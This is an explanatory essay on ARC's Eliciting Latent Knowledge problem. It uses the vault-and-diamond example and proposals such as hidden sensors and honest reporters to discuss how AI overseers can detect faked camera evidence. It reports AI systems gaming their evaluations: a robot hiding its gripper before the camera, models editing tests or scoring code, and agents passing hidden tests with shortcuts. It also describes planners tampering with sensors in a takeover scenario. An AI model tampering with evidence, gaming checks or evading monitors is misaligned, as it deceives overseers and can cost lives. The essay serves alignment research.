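# Telling apparent safety from actual safety in what an AI reports

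## Why can a picture of happy humans mislead an AI's overseers?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it has worked out about the world, including events that no camera or other sensor shows to its overseers. The name comes from a long report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published in December 2021. Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra wrote the report. Christiano founded ARC after running a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models (making them do what people intend), and Cotra was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Other researchers had raised similar problems over the previous ten years. ARC contributed a simple set-up that makes the difficulty easy to see and a strict way of judging proposed solutions.

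*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) begins with a machine that chooses its actions by forecasting pictures. Its predictor is a model that has learned to forecast what cameras and other sensors will show if the machine carries out a given plan. Its planner uses the predictor to get forecasts for many candidate plans. People judge how good some of the forecasts look, and another model learns to imitate those judgments so that people don't have to review every forecast. The machine then carries out the plan whose forecast scores best.

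Let *o* stand for what the camera has shown so far, *a* for a plan, *P* for the predictor and *S* for the learned score. The planner picks the plan *a* for which *S*(*P*(*o*, *a*)) is largest. This score depends on the predicted picture, not on the world itself, so a plan's actual effects count only as far as they change that picture.

Roboticists now build small systems like this. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes one common method: propose some actions, generate a video of what each would lead to, and score the videos against an objective. In *WB-RSI* (2026), a video model predicts camera frames for a handful of candidate movements, and a scorer rates them by, for example, how high the robot lifts an object. This planner searches far less widely than ARC had in mind. It chooses from a short list of familiar movements and drops any that match a known failure, so it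 is unlikely to find a strange plan.

### The vault and the diamond

ARC's toy example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. Its many sensors and moving parts can work together to stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate them, so leaves that to an AI system of the kind just described.

Some plans are simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish, but many are far too complicated. The owner can still judge how they end, because anyone can look at a forecast and see whether the diamond is on its pedestal. The system is useful because it can carry out defences that no human could have designed or checked, and people need only recognise a good result.

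Suppose one of the complicated plans ends with the diamond gone and either a photograph of it taped over the camera lens or a convincing fake on the pedestal. The forecast looks exactly as it would if the diamond were safe. (Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the report, uses the photograph example.) Sensor tampering here means any action that makes the sensors show a good outcome whether or not that outcome happened.

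The diamond stands in for people. A much more capable system might have much wider responsibilities, and its overseers might choose among futures by checking that the humans on camera look safe and happy. Such a picture is ordinarily good evidence that people are well, because it normally comes from filming living, contented people. If a plan produces the same picture some other way, the picture is no longer evidence of that, and the overseers would approve a future in which everyone was dead as readily as one in which everyone was well. ARC claims in an appendix to its report that a working solution to ELK could distinguish those two futures even if people understood neither.

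### How a search arrives at a fake

This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it and no part of the machine has a motive to deceive. Suppose the planner scores each plan by the predicted chance that the camera will show a diamond. To use invented numbers, the best real defence of the vault stops the robber 95 times in 100, so it scores 0.95. Covering the lens with a photograph makes the camera show a diamond 99 times in 100, whatever the robber does, so that plan scores 0.99. The planner chooses the photograph because it scores higher, just as it would choose the higher-scoring of two real defences.

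The search does not always choose a fake. If guarding the diamond is easy, an honest plan may get the highest possible score, and a narrow search may never find a fake. But the score gives no reason to prefer the honest plan, and a wider search can find more plans of both kinds. A better predictor does not help either, because it forecasts faked pictures as reliably as real ones.

Astral Codex Ten describes a system that learns from ratings instead of comparing forecasts. When a thief tapes up the photograph of the diamond, the raters approve of what they see. Training rewarded the AI for pictures of a diamond, and the photograph is one. The thief has not outwitted the AI, which might be able to stop the robbery.

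This has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano co-wrote, describes work in which people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal, and an algorithm inferred from their choices what to reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. That fix depended on someone noticing and understanding the trick, and the vault's owner cannot count on that.

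Today's AI agents offer a looser parallel to the machine in the vault. In both cases, what the evaluator measures differs from what the evaluator wants. The US standards agency NIST reports that the evaluation group METR saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. In his August 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects developers to keep training more powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at a task or to appear to. These agents still differ from the machine in the vault, which ARC called a "simplified caricature" of a difficulty it expected to emerge later.

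Christiano and colleagues agree that we could avoid the risk by refusing to build machines that act on plans nobody understands. But they worry that choosing plans by predicted results may turn out to work very well. That would create strong incentives to build such systems, and someone might deploy them despite the danger.

### What the predictor has to work out

The hopeful part of the argument is that the machine already contains some of the information its overseers lack. In the photograph example, a predictor that tracked the robber's movements but missed the photograph would wrongly forecast a picture of an empty pedestal. To forecast the picture correctly, its internal calculation must differ depending on whether the lens is covered.

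To make this concrete, ARC supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and each variable has a probability given the ones that point to it. Some variables might be broad ("Is the diamond in the room?") and others detailed (the voltage on a wire). The predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and for the plan, computes the probabilities of everything else, and uses them to predict the later footage. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will have tampered with the camera, the tampering must show up somewhere in those probabilities. ARC acknowledges that real neural networks are messier and uses the Bayes net only as a test case.

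Whether the predictor "knows" about the tampering depends on what counts as knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues do not formally define. They list informal signs of it, including that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that this improves the model's forecasts. By that standard, there is a stronger case that the predictor knows the camera has stopped showing the room than that it knows where the diamond is. Once the photograph is up, the picture is the same whether the diamond stays or goes. A predictor that only forecasts this one camera therefore gains little from tracking the diamond, unless the photograph may later fall down or another sensor may pick something up. It does need to track whether the camera still shows the room, and that may be all the owner needs to learn. Christiano and colleagues point out that people who hear that the video does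 not show what is really happening can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

Experiments give some reason not to infer too much from an accurate forecast. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether models that predict sequences well also learn the mechanism behind them, and found that they often do not; they may rely on coarser summaries of the situation. In the clearest case, described in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) predicted planetary motion very accurately, yet gravitational forces did not emerge in its internal representations, even after training on as many as 20 billion tokens. A predictor might likewise have the rule "after plans of this kind the picture stays still" without having anything like a person's idea of a covered lens.

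Two theoretical results point somewhat the other way. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's choices. Their proof assumed that the agent observes its environment completely. Cifuentes (2026) removed that assumption in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. ARC's machine has a predictor by design, so the theorem matters mostly for other designs. A capable agent built without an explicit predictor would still have learned a predictive model. Neither proof shows that the learned model uses concepts people would recognise.

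### Getting the knowledge out

Latent knowledge is the set of facts that the predictor relies on but that its forecast of the sensors does not show. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which formally defines the problem, takes "latent" to mean hidden from whoever is asking the questions. The AI need not have sensors that people lack. In one of the paper's examples, a drone and its human operator receive the same readings from a laser scanner. The operator cannot interpret the cloud of points, but the drone can infer from it the size and shape of nearby objects.

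Their definition also separates honesty from truth. An answer is true if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the AI's own model of the world, given what the AI has observed. If the diamond is gone but the AI's model gives an 80% chance that it is still there, answering "yes, it is there" is honest but false. ELK is the problem of finding a way to train a capable AI to be honest in this sense, including about things its trainers cannot observe. The last condition makes the problem hard, because trainers cannot directly reward a correct answer that they cannot check.

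ARC proposes adding a reporter, a part of the model that answers people's questions using what the predictor has worked out. In a simplified picture, the predictor first works out what is going on and then turns the result into a video. The reporter attaches to the first stage as a second output (a "head") and turns the same result into answers. The owner could then ask of every plan whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room. The planner would still look for the best-scoring forecast, but only among plans for which the answer was yes. If the reporter is honest, this would rule out a plan that fools the camera with a photograph.

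ARC requires the enlarged model to run about as fast as the original, do its original job about as well, and take a similar amount of computation to train. Without these conditions, developers would have an economic reason to prefer the version that cannot answer questions. Above all, the model must never give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" that a different one is better. The obvious training method, using only questions that people can answer with confidence, does not ensure honesty on other questions, because a reporter that merely learned to say what a person would conclude from the video would do just as well in training.

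ARC judges such proposals by their worst case. In a game its researchers play, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which it would fail. The situation can be unlikely, as long as it isn't contradictory or physically impossible. The breaker has to show that the model understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong about something concrete, and that it had the right answer available. Suppose an AI guarding a vault predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the AI is going to swap in a fake. If its reporter says the real diamond is still in the room, the breaker has met all three conditions. When the breaker succeeds, the builder has to start again.

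Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. Counterexamples on paper are also quick to produce, whereas some failures are hard to test on models that are still too weak to show them. The group was fairly hopeful. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the publication, presented ELK as part of a plan for solving alignment in the worst case, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, with a 25% chance of major progress within a year. A method that survived such a strict standard would deserve a good deal of trust, but one that fails on paper might still work on most of the models people actually build, and the game doesn't measure how often that happens.

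## Would more cameras and closer inspection settle the question?

The owner of the vault could try to collect better evidence before asking the machine what it knows. A second camera might show that a photograph has been taped over the first. Early in their report, Christiano and colleagues consider having many cameras watch one another, so that a plan would have to tamper with all of them at once, and having people study the pictures more closely. They think it is sensible to install many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan may still get past the sensors. They also dislike an arrangement in which the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the machine that guards it.

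Several researchers responded with cleverer ways of gathering evidence. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano describes at least one situation in which each proposal would fail. He claims only that these failures are possible, doesn't estimate how likely they are, and allows that the proposals may work in practice. A possible failure is enough to rule out a proposal in ARC's worst-case game, but someone guarding a vault would also want to know how much the sensors help.

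### Adding sensors

In the earlier invented scores, the best real defence got 0.95 and a photograph over the lens got 0.99. Suppose the planner now needs every camera to show a diamond, each camera needs its own photograph, and each photograph works 99 times in 100, independently of the others. Faking all *n* cameras then scores 0.99ⁿ. With five cameras that is about 0.951, still slightly above the real defence. With six it is about 0.941, so the planner switches to guarding the diamond.

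Adding cameras only helps if a trick that fools one camera can fail to fool another. A good glass copy of the diamond on the pedestal fools them all, so its score stays the same no matter how many cameras the owner adds. Scales or a heat probe might expose the copy because they measure something other than appearance.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result about AI models that earn reward in training whenever an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, accepts their answer. The checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If its verdicts are the only evidence of correctness, the training record looks statistically the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Any alarm based on that record therefore goes off just as often in either case, even with more verdicts from the same checker. Independent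 audits can help because they establish whether particular accepted answers are correct. In the experiments, a correction based on such audits reduced the accepted errors and increased the correct answers.

A new sensor is useful to the vault's owner if it gives different readings for a real diamond and a fake. But an audit needs someone who can find out the truth. A jeweller can recognise a glass copy, but perhaps nobody can recognise a plan that exploits physics people don't understand.

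### Hiding sensors

Another proposal is to install a second set of sensors and never train the predictor to forecast their readings. The people who answer training questions about the vault see the readings from both sets, so they will sometimes notice tampering that the original cameras missed. Their better answers then train the reporter.

Christiano's counterexample is a reporter that estimates what all the sensors show, including the hidden ones, and then gives the answer a person would reach from those readings. ARC calls a reporter that imitates people's conclusions a human simulator. It would match the training answers but would be wrong whenever tampering fooled all the sensors. The extra computation might be small. The AI may detect the new sensors, or work out where they are likely to be from the owner's past behaviour. Even if it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can estimate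 what the sensor would show and include that in the evidence.

One reader objected that the operators control the training data, so they could train the model only on data from before they installed the new sensors. That might hide a particular microphone from the model. But Christiano doubted that developers could remove a capable model's knowledge of whole kinds of sensor without harming its performance, because a model that knows a lot about human civilisation will know that people can build microphones.

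A variant uses imaginary sensors. The developers place real sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then have it predict the readings of many sensors that don't exist. But every description in training referred to a real sensor. If the model can detect that a sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as a strange entry someone typed into the dataset, and its prediction may be useless. And if the AI finds and tampers with every sensor, the accurate prediction for an imaginary one may be a tampered reading. In Christiano's most extreme case, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with copies that respond convincingly to any test. Someone who breaks an egg hears it crack and sees a yolk that the machines have just made.

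Wentworth's *some hacky elk ideas* proposes a different use for hidden sensors, one that needs no reporter. The predictor forecasts the readings of all the sensors, but the planner's score depends on only some of them. People then compare the forecasts for the scored and unscored sensors, and a mismatch suggests tampering. Fooling the unscored sensors doesn't raise the planner's score, so the planner won't do it if it takes any resources that could make the fake on the scored sensors more reliable.

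This is a good argument about the planner, but it does not cover a thief who wants to deceive the owner and so has a reason to fool every sensor. The planner could also fool a hidden camera by accident. One commenter pointed out that a screen placed some distance from two neighbouring cameras fools both, even if the planner gained only from fooling one. Another added that a large grid of scored cameras makes this worse, because the easiest fake may then be one that fools them all, such as a counterfeit diamond. The best sensor to hide is therefore of a quite different kind from the scored cameras.

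Commenters also noticed that the check becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the hidden sensors expose tampering, the developers change the system, and they repeat this until a version passes. That version may be honest, or its tampering may happen to get past the hidden sensors too, so a pass after many failures is weaker evidence of honesty than a pass on the first attempt.

Software tests provide some evidence of how well hidden checks work in practice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI coding agents programming problems with visible tests and held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. On clearly specified problems, no agent that wrote in the expected answers passed both the visible and hidden tests. But in three cases Anthropic's Claude Code, running a 2025 model, passed both with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The hidden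 tests were a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gap. An AI judge that read the code caught nearly all the cheating, and the hidden tests added little to it. Reading the code is like inspecting the plan instead of the picture, but the vault's owner cannot do that when the plan is beyond human understanding.

Hidden judges show a similar pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with another model judging the answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger judges not used in training then marked the same answers. On medical questions with a weak training judge, this panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited items at the start of training and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.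 The panel exposed the gaming, but it used the same list of criteria as the training judge. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges working without the list preferred the model's answers from before the training.

Hidden checks also work only if the system does not recognise them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. People deliberately designed the software to do this, but a capable AI might learn to recognise tests without being designed to.

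### Asking another AI to design a test

The owner could also investigate afterwards. If every sensor indicates that the diamond is safe, another AI might design an experiment to prove otherwise, perhaps by guiding the owner through building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. But if the tampering also affects the instruments that record the result, or what the owner sees while carrying out the steps, no experiment may reveal the truth. An AI's own need for working sensors may not deter it from such thorough tampering. Christiano says it may have built other sensors by then, or it may store the real information in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video, in a form that it can read and people cannot.

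False alarms are also a risk, because an AI that has to produce evidence of tampering might tamper with the sensors to get it. If it can do this in any vault, the owner can learn nothing from a suspicious result. The owner could allow only experiments simple enough to follow, but that leaves a human experimenter trying to outwit a very powerful manipulator.

Counting steps seems more promising, but it can fail when the tampering is extensive. Uncovering existing tampering ought to be quicker than staging a false alarm, but Christiano gives a made-up formula in which it takes *N* steps to undo and reveal 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering. Tampering that took 200 steps takes only 10 to reveal, while tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300, which is more than the 200 needed for a simple false alarm. By this measure, a vault tampered with this thoroughly looks no more suspicious than an untouched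 one.

### Comparing a plan with tampering that people recognise

People might also catch a hidden fake through its resemblance to an obvious one. A plan that replaces the camera's picture has to specify what the new picture will show. A nearly identical plan might show something physically impossible, which anyone would recognise as tampering. The owner could then reject the original plan because it is so similar, without understanding how either works. Hidden and obvious tampering may also begin with the same steps, in which case interrupting a plan halfway could expose the tampering.

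Christiano's counterexample is a plan that stops working if anyone changes it. The AI might first compute a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that will almost certainly change if any action changes. It might then install a device that cuts power to its motors unless its actions match the code. Changing action 34,279 would then stop the machine instead of producing an obvious fake. A more realistic plan might be fragile because it must prepare for a chaotic environment, where a change at step 17 affects what is possible at step 140. Two plans may also be alike in a way that matters to the AI but look entirely different to people. If the owner rejects every plan that resembles obvious tampering, the only tampering plans left for the planner to find may be fragile ones.

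A later version of the idea compares the reporter's answers instead of the plans. Sam Marks proposed it in a contest that the Alignment Research Center ran in early 2022, and it was among the winners listed in *ELK prize results*. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond. This takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and a quarter on the third. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two camera frames, so the cameras miss it. Events in the room barely differ between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answer. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe. Training could penalise such jumps when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. But a small internal change may represent a large change in the world. For example, if a predictor stores facts as sentences,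 adding the word "not" reverses a fact.

### Does a perfect fake matter?

Another reader of Christiano's post asked whether all tampering is harmful. If people can never tell the tampered result from the real one, and their own judgement is undamaged, it is not obvious that they are worse off. Protecting people's judgement and hiding some sensors might then be easier than solving ELK. Christiano replied that in some sense this is what ARC wants to do, which is why it is content with a narrow version of ELK, limited to questions people already understand. But some tampering still matters, because there have to be real, happy humans, not just camera images of them, deliberating about what to do in conditions they believe will help them work it out.

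The reader's point is fairly strong for the diamond, since an owner who could never detect a copy might lose little. It is much weaker for the people on camera. If they are dead, convincing pictures do not help them, and they can no longer correct anyone's mistakes.

The reader then asked whether uncorrupted humans could keep adding sensors afterwards until the difference between fooling every sensor and being honest no longer mattered. But only living people who are free to act can add sensors, and whether there would be any is in doubt. So the sensors that protect people's lives have to be good enough before the machine acts.

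The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives some reasons to think more cameras and closer inspection could be enough. Developers could install many overlapping sensors and use AI systems to look for weaknesses. Reviewers would only have to decide whether a record of actions and observations might result from tampering, and they could reject anything odd. Even today, it is hard to imagine a human rebellion that succeeded and left no trace. In a later discussion, Christiano thought it quite plausible that cryptographic hardware that destroys a secret key when it detects interference could help protect sensors against vastly superhuman attackers. The hardware would still need sensors that can detect interference.

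The Alignment Research Center still has two fears about relying on this approach. First, if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, machines that seized control could rewrite the data, however good the cameras were. Second, if the most capable AI systems would tamper whenever they could, and only the balance of physical power prevented them, one mistaken assumption or outside shock could make the whole arrangement collapse.

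Varied and partly hidden sensors are still worth having, especially against systems that consider few plans, because they make simple fakes fail. Researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well detectors catch tampering. But good sensor readings do not show how close the planner is to finding a fake that works. In the example with six cameras, the planner protects the diamond until a wider search finds the glass copy, and the vault's record shows no problems until then. ARC warns that repeatedly improving the measurements could similarly produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then suddenly disempower humanity.

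## How can a report separate two outcomes that nobody understands?

Suppose the machine has a reporter that honestly answers questions from what the predictor has worked out, but the overseers still cannot follow most of the machine's plans. Christiano and colleagues consider this case in an appendix on subtle manipulation, which means changing what people will later want or conclude by steps that look harmless to them. They compare two futures in which the cameras show happy humans. In one, the humans are safe, and in the other, every human is dead. Each comes about "for reasons you don't understand", and they claim that a solution to ELK would still let the overseers tell the two apart. They do not claim that it would let the overseers tell random noise from a clever plan that works in ways people do not understand.

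The overseers can understand a plan's result even though they don't understand its means. The means might involve new machines or undiscovered physics, but everyone knows the difference between being alive and being dead. Ajeya Cotra made the same point when answering questions under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report. If a robber used new technology to steal the diamond and hack the camera, the AI might be unable to explain most of what had happened, but people would still understand that the diamond was gone.

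A later post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Finding gliders in the game of life*, applies this to an AI that has to put a real strawberry on a plate. The AI might have to fight a complicated military campaign to protect the convoy carrying the last strawberry on Earth. An equally complicated plan might deliver a fake that no human would detect. ARC wants a method that can tell these plans apart even though nobody could follow either one.

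### Questions that people already understand

ARC calls its version of the problem narrow elicitation. The reporter has to give correct answers only to questions that already mean something to people, and only where the answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was going on. "Are the people in this room alive?" normally qualifies, but whether some alien form of life matters morally does not, because Christiano and colleagues think answering it might take concepts people don't yet have. They also accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

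They think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive and well and leave them room to become wiser, people can settle the harder questions later. Borderline cases matter less because in a world that is going well, it is clear that the humans are alive and healthy. If that has become unclear, something has already gone wrong, and the overseers can reject the plan without deciding whether the humans still count as alive and healthy.

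Two readers of the announcement doubted that the questions are this clear. Charlie Steiner pointed out that human judgement depends on how humans happen to model the world. A search for high-scoring plans may therefore find exactly the cases where the details of that model matter. Ramana Kumar asked how a question could be unambiguous if no set of observations would let a person answer it.

Christiano replied to Kumar that one can imagine a simple toy universe and know exactly which of its features lead people to believe that a diamond is present. One can then say whether those features are there in a new situation, even if no inhabitant could detect them. He admitted that ARC has no precise definition of "no ambiguity". Mark Xu added that the right answer is roughly the one people would give if the sensors were working as intended, and that it doesn't require long reflection about a strange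 world.

The reply to Kumar seems right, since a locked box either contains a diamond or does not, whether or not anyone can open it. Steiner's worry is harder to dismiss. It has little force when everyone is dead, but if the only check is "are they alive?", a planner might find a plan that keeps people alive but sedated and propped up in front of the camera, so the overseers would have to ask about much more than whether people are alive.

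### The ordinary story behind the picture

What the overseers really want to know is the picture's causal history, the chain of events that produced it. People looking at a forecast of happy humans have a simple story in mind. The AI met the humans' needs and kept them safe, so they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same picture:

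- The data reaching the overseers may not come from the camera at all, as when someone replays an old recording.
- The light detectors inside the camera may have failed.
- The camera may work but point at a moving picture of a human.
- It may be filming automata built to look like humans.
- It may be filming real humans whom someone has trained to act happy.
- The original humans may be there, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

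The list starts at the overseers' end of the chain and works back to what happens in people's minds. The first four histories are possible even if everyone is dead. In the last two, somebody is still alive, so the overseers would need to ask whether these are the same people as before and whether they are acting of their own accord.

Christiano and colleagues argue that in all these histories, once the ordinary chain is broken, the picture could look like almost anything. A screen in front of a camera can show static, a cartoon or an empty room. It shows people going about their day only because someone worked hard to make it look that way. Neurons under outside control could likewise produce a wide range of strange behaviour, and the person seems normal only because the operator is imitating how that person usually acts. No such effort is needed when living people stand in front of a working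 camera.

If two cameras film a woman lifting a cup, both show it at the same height because there is only one cup. Anyone faking the two feeds has to draw the cup twice and make the drawings agree. The Alignment Research Center explains in its later post on distinguishing mechanisms that real readings fit together because they reflect a coherent world, whereas somebody has to design faked readings to fit together. The two futures in the appendix therefore have different causes, even though they look identical and people understand neither.

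The "someone" who does the extra work can be the planner's search, which rejects thousands of botched fakes because their forecasts look wrong and keeps the rare one that looks right. Some misleading pictures need no new work. A camera frozen on its last frame keeps showing happy people. That picture looks right because real people stood there earlier, but it no longer depends on how they are now, so the ordinary story is still false.

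The ordinary story can also apply when the AI's concepts differ greatly from people's. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no notion of a chair as a single lasting object. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. Christiano and colleagues want it to answer yes, because people explain why the chair looks identical at 7:05 and 7:06 by saying it is the same chair. If someone had swapped the chair for a lookalike in between, the explanation "nothing happened to it" would be plainly wrong, even if the swap relied on principles that people don't understand.

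People's story may even contain a mistaken theory. For example, overseers might think that miasma (bad air) causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. It should not say so if a poisoner used the guest list to make them ill, because the poisoner reproduced the pattern without that cause. ARC admits that the boundaries are fuzzier here and would not count a failure in such a case as a serious objection to a method.

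### Where the unexplained part lies

The reporter only has to deny the ordinary story when it is false, without describing what really happened. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it happened by chance" as the explanation, or an admission that something beyond the person's understanding produced the picture.

Both futures contain something that the reporter cannot explain to people, but at different points in the chain of causes. Suppose the overseers ask why happy humans appear on camera. If everyone is dead, an honest reporter will say that the picture does not come from living humans, and that the overseers would not understand where it does come from. If everyone is safe, it will say that living humans are standing in front of a working camera. The reporter then has to say that a cause is beyond the overseers only if they ask why those humans survived. The answers to the first question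 are enough for the overseers to approve the second future and reject the first.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the same structure for the vault. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped the thief, or because the thief tampered with the camera and with a pressure plate under the diamond. In the first two cases, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe. In the third, the two readings also have a common cause, but it is the thief's tampering. A new medicine is like a new defence. The patient should appear healthy on camera for the ordinary reason, that she is healthy, even though her recovery has a cause that nobody has seen before.

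A former ARC researcher doubts, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, that anyone can draw this line in practice. Suppose the examples of normal operation contain no nanobots. Then a robber's swarm of nanobots lifts the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond drops back into place. The researcher finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this as the diamond staying in the vault for the usual reason and still count camera tampering as unusual. The researcher expects false alarms even when a robber just brings a different kind of drill.

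This is a serious problem for a detector that has to learn from examples what is usual. It matters much less for the claim about the two futures, which assumes an honest reporter. If asked, an honest reporter would say that the diamond is in the vault and that the camera is showing it, however strange the battle was. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to state "for the usual reason" as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on the idea is mostly on hold.

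One question is not enough when the unfamiliar cause acts on the people themselves. Christiano and colleagues suggest continuing to ask why. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it counts as a strawberry, but its history is very unusual because no plant produced it. A strawberry from a field came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything strange. Overseers could trace a person in the same way, asking at each step whether the person is the previous day's person one day older, until they reach a day before the AI started work.

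A perfect copy fails this test. In its strawberry discussion, the Alignment Research Center concludes that an AI that has to move a person may not kill that person and create an exact copy at the destination. The author at first thought that rejecting exact copies was a flaw, but later decided that it was correct. Some philosophers would say that the copy is the same person. An overseer who isn't sure can still reject the plan, and loses only whatever advantage that plan had over the next best one.

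### When does a predictor know the answer?

An honest reporter can pass on only what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues list signs which together would strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave:

- The question is plainly about some fact in the world, both in this case and in the training examples.
- The two answers are far apart, so that the error is more than a slightly wrong estimate.
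- The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The AI understands how people use the words, and answers correctly where people can work out the truth.
- The fact matters to the task the model trained on, so that the best forecast depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking is part of why the model does well.
- In this particular case, the same feature makes the model's output fit the real world much better than it would fit a world where the answer it gave was true.

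As with the photograph over the lens, a predictor may show these signs when asked whether the feed is live but not when asked whether the people are alive.

The overseers should therefore insist on a clear yes before they accept a plan. If they rejected plans only when the reporter's answer was that people would die, they might accept one where the predictor no longer tracked the people at all. They should ask both whether the people are alive and whether the camera is showing them.

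Christiano and colleagues don't offer these signs as a definition. They don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary case, and they accept that a model might show every sign and still, intuitively, not know the answer. For now they rely on human judgement, and they don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem. They think they can work without one because every method proposed so far fails in cases where the model clearly knew better. It would already be considerable progress if researchers had to argue about whether a model knew.

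Friedl and colleagues built their formal definition of honesty on causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and the variables around it affect one another. Anyone applying the definition to a trained network still has to work out the network's model of the world.

A predictor could also conceivably forecast a fake correctly without having anything inside it that separates the fake from the real one. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with prime numbers. To apply the Fermat test to a whole number *n*, one picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes whichever *a* one picks, and so do a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone with only this test could not tell 561 from a prime, although the two pass for different reasons.

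If a predictor's grasp of "happy humans" were like that, even a perfectly honest reporter would have no difference to report. ARC calls this an extremely weird situation, in which an AI skilfully kills everyone without knowing that it is doing so. One could define "knowledge" so that such a case did not count as a failure of ELK, but everyone would still die, and ARC warns against using a vague word to hide failures that nobody understands. The claim about the two futures therefore requires both a predictor whose computation treats them differently and a reporter that is honest about the difference. It is mildly encouraging that better tests for primes exist, but mathematicians had to discover them separately.

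### Choosing among three plans

A hypothetical example shows how useful the report is. A machine has to protect a town and has three plans. The overseers can understand the first, which uses familiar defences. They can't understand the second, which uses an unknown kind of defence, or the third, which lets everyone die and fakes the camera feed.

| Plan | Chance that people look well on camera | Chance that people are alive | Do the overseers understand it? | Honest answer to "Would a happy picture show living people?" |
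|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Familiar defence | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Unfamiliar defence | 0.99 | 0.99 | No | Yes |
| 3. Faked feed | 0.999 | 0 | No | No |

Overseers who choose by the camera alone take plan 3, because it has the highest score, 0.999, and everyone dies. If they reject whatever they do not understand, they are left with plan 1, and the town survives 95 times in 100. If they first drop every plan for which the reporter does not answer yes and then choose by the camera, they take plan 2, and the town survives 99 times in 100.

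The report matters most when the camera doesn't help. If plan 3 also scored 0.99, the overseers would see the same score for plans 2 and 3 and wouldn't understand the steps of either. Only the reporter's answer would distinguish the two plans, and the overseers still wouldn't know how either one worked.

Refusing every plan that nobody understands is much safer than trusting the camera, but in this example it raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 5%. If the town faced ten independent threats like this one, it would survive them all about 90% of the time with plan 2 and about 60% of the time with plan 1. With a gap this large, people would be tempted to use plans they do not understand, whether or not they had a reporter they could trust.

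We can also use these numbers to work out how reliable the reporter has to be. Suppose it always approves the two real defences but sometimes approves the fake by mistake. Each mistake leads to failure, because the planner will choose the fake for its higher camera score. With one fake among the plans, using the reporter beats refusing unfamiliar plans only if the reporter misses the fake less than about 4% of the time. A wider search can turn up more fakes, so it needs a more reliable reporter. If it turns up a hundred that all score above 0.99, and the reporter's mistakes are independent, the reporter can miss only about one fake in 2,400.

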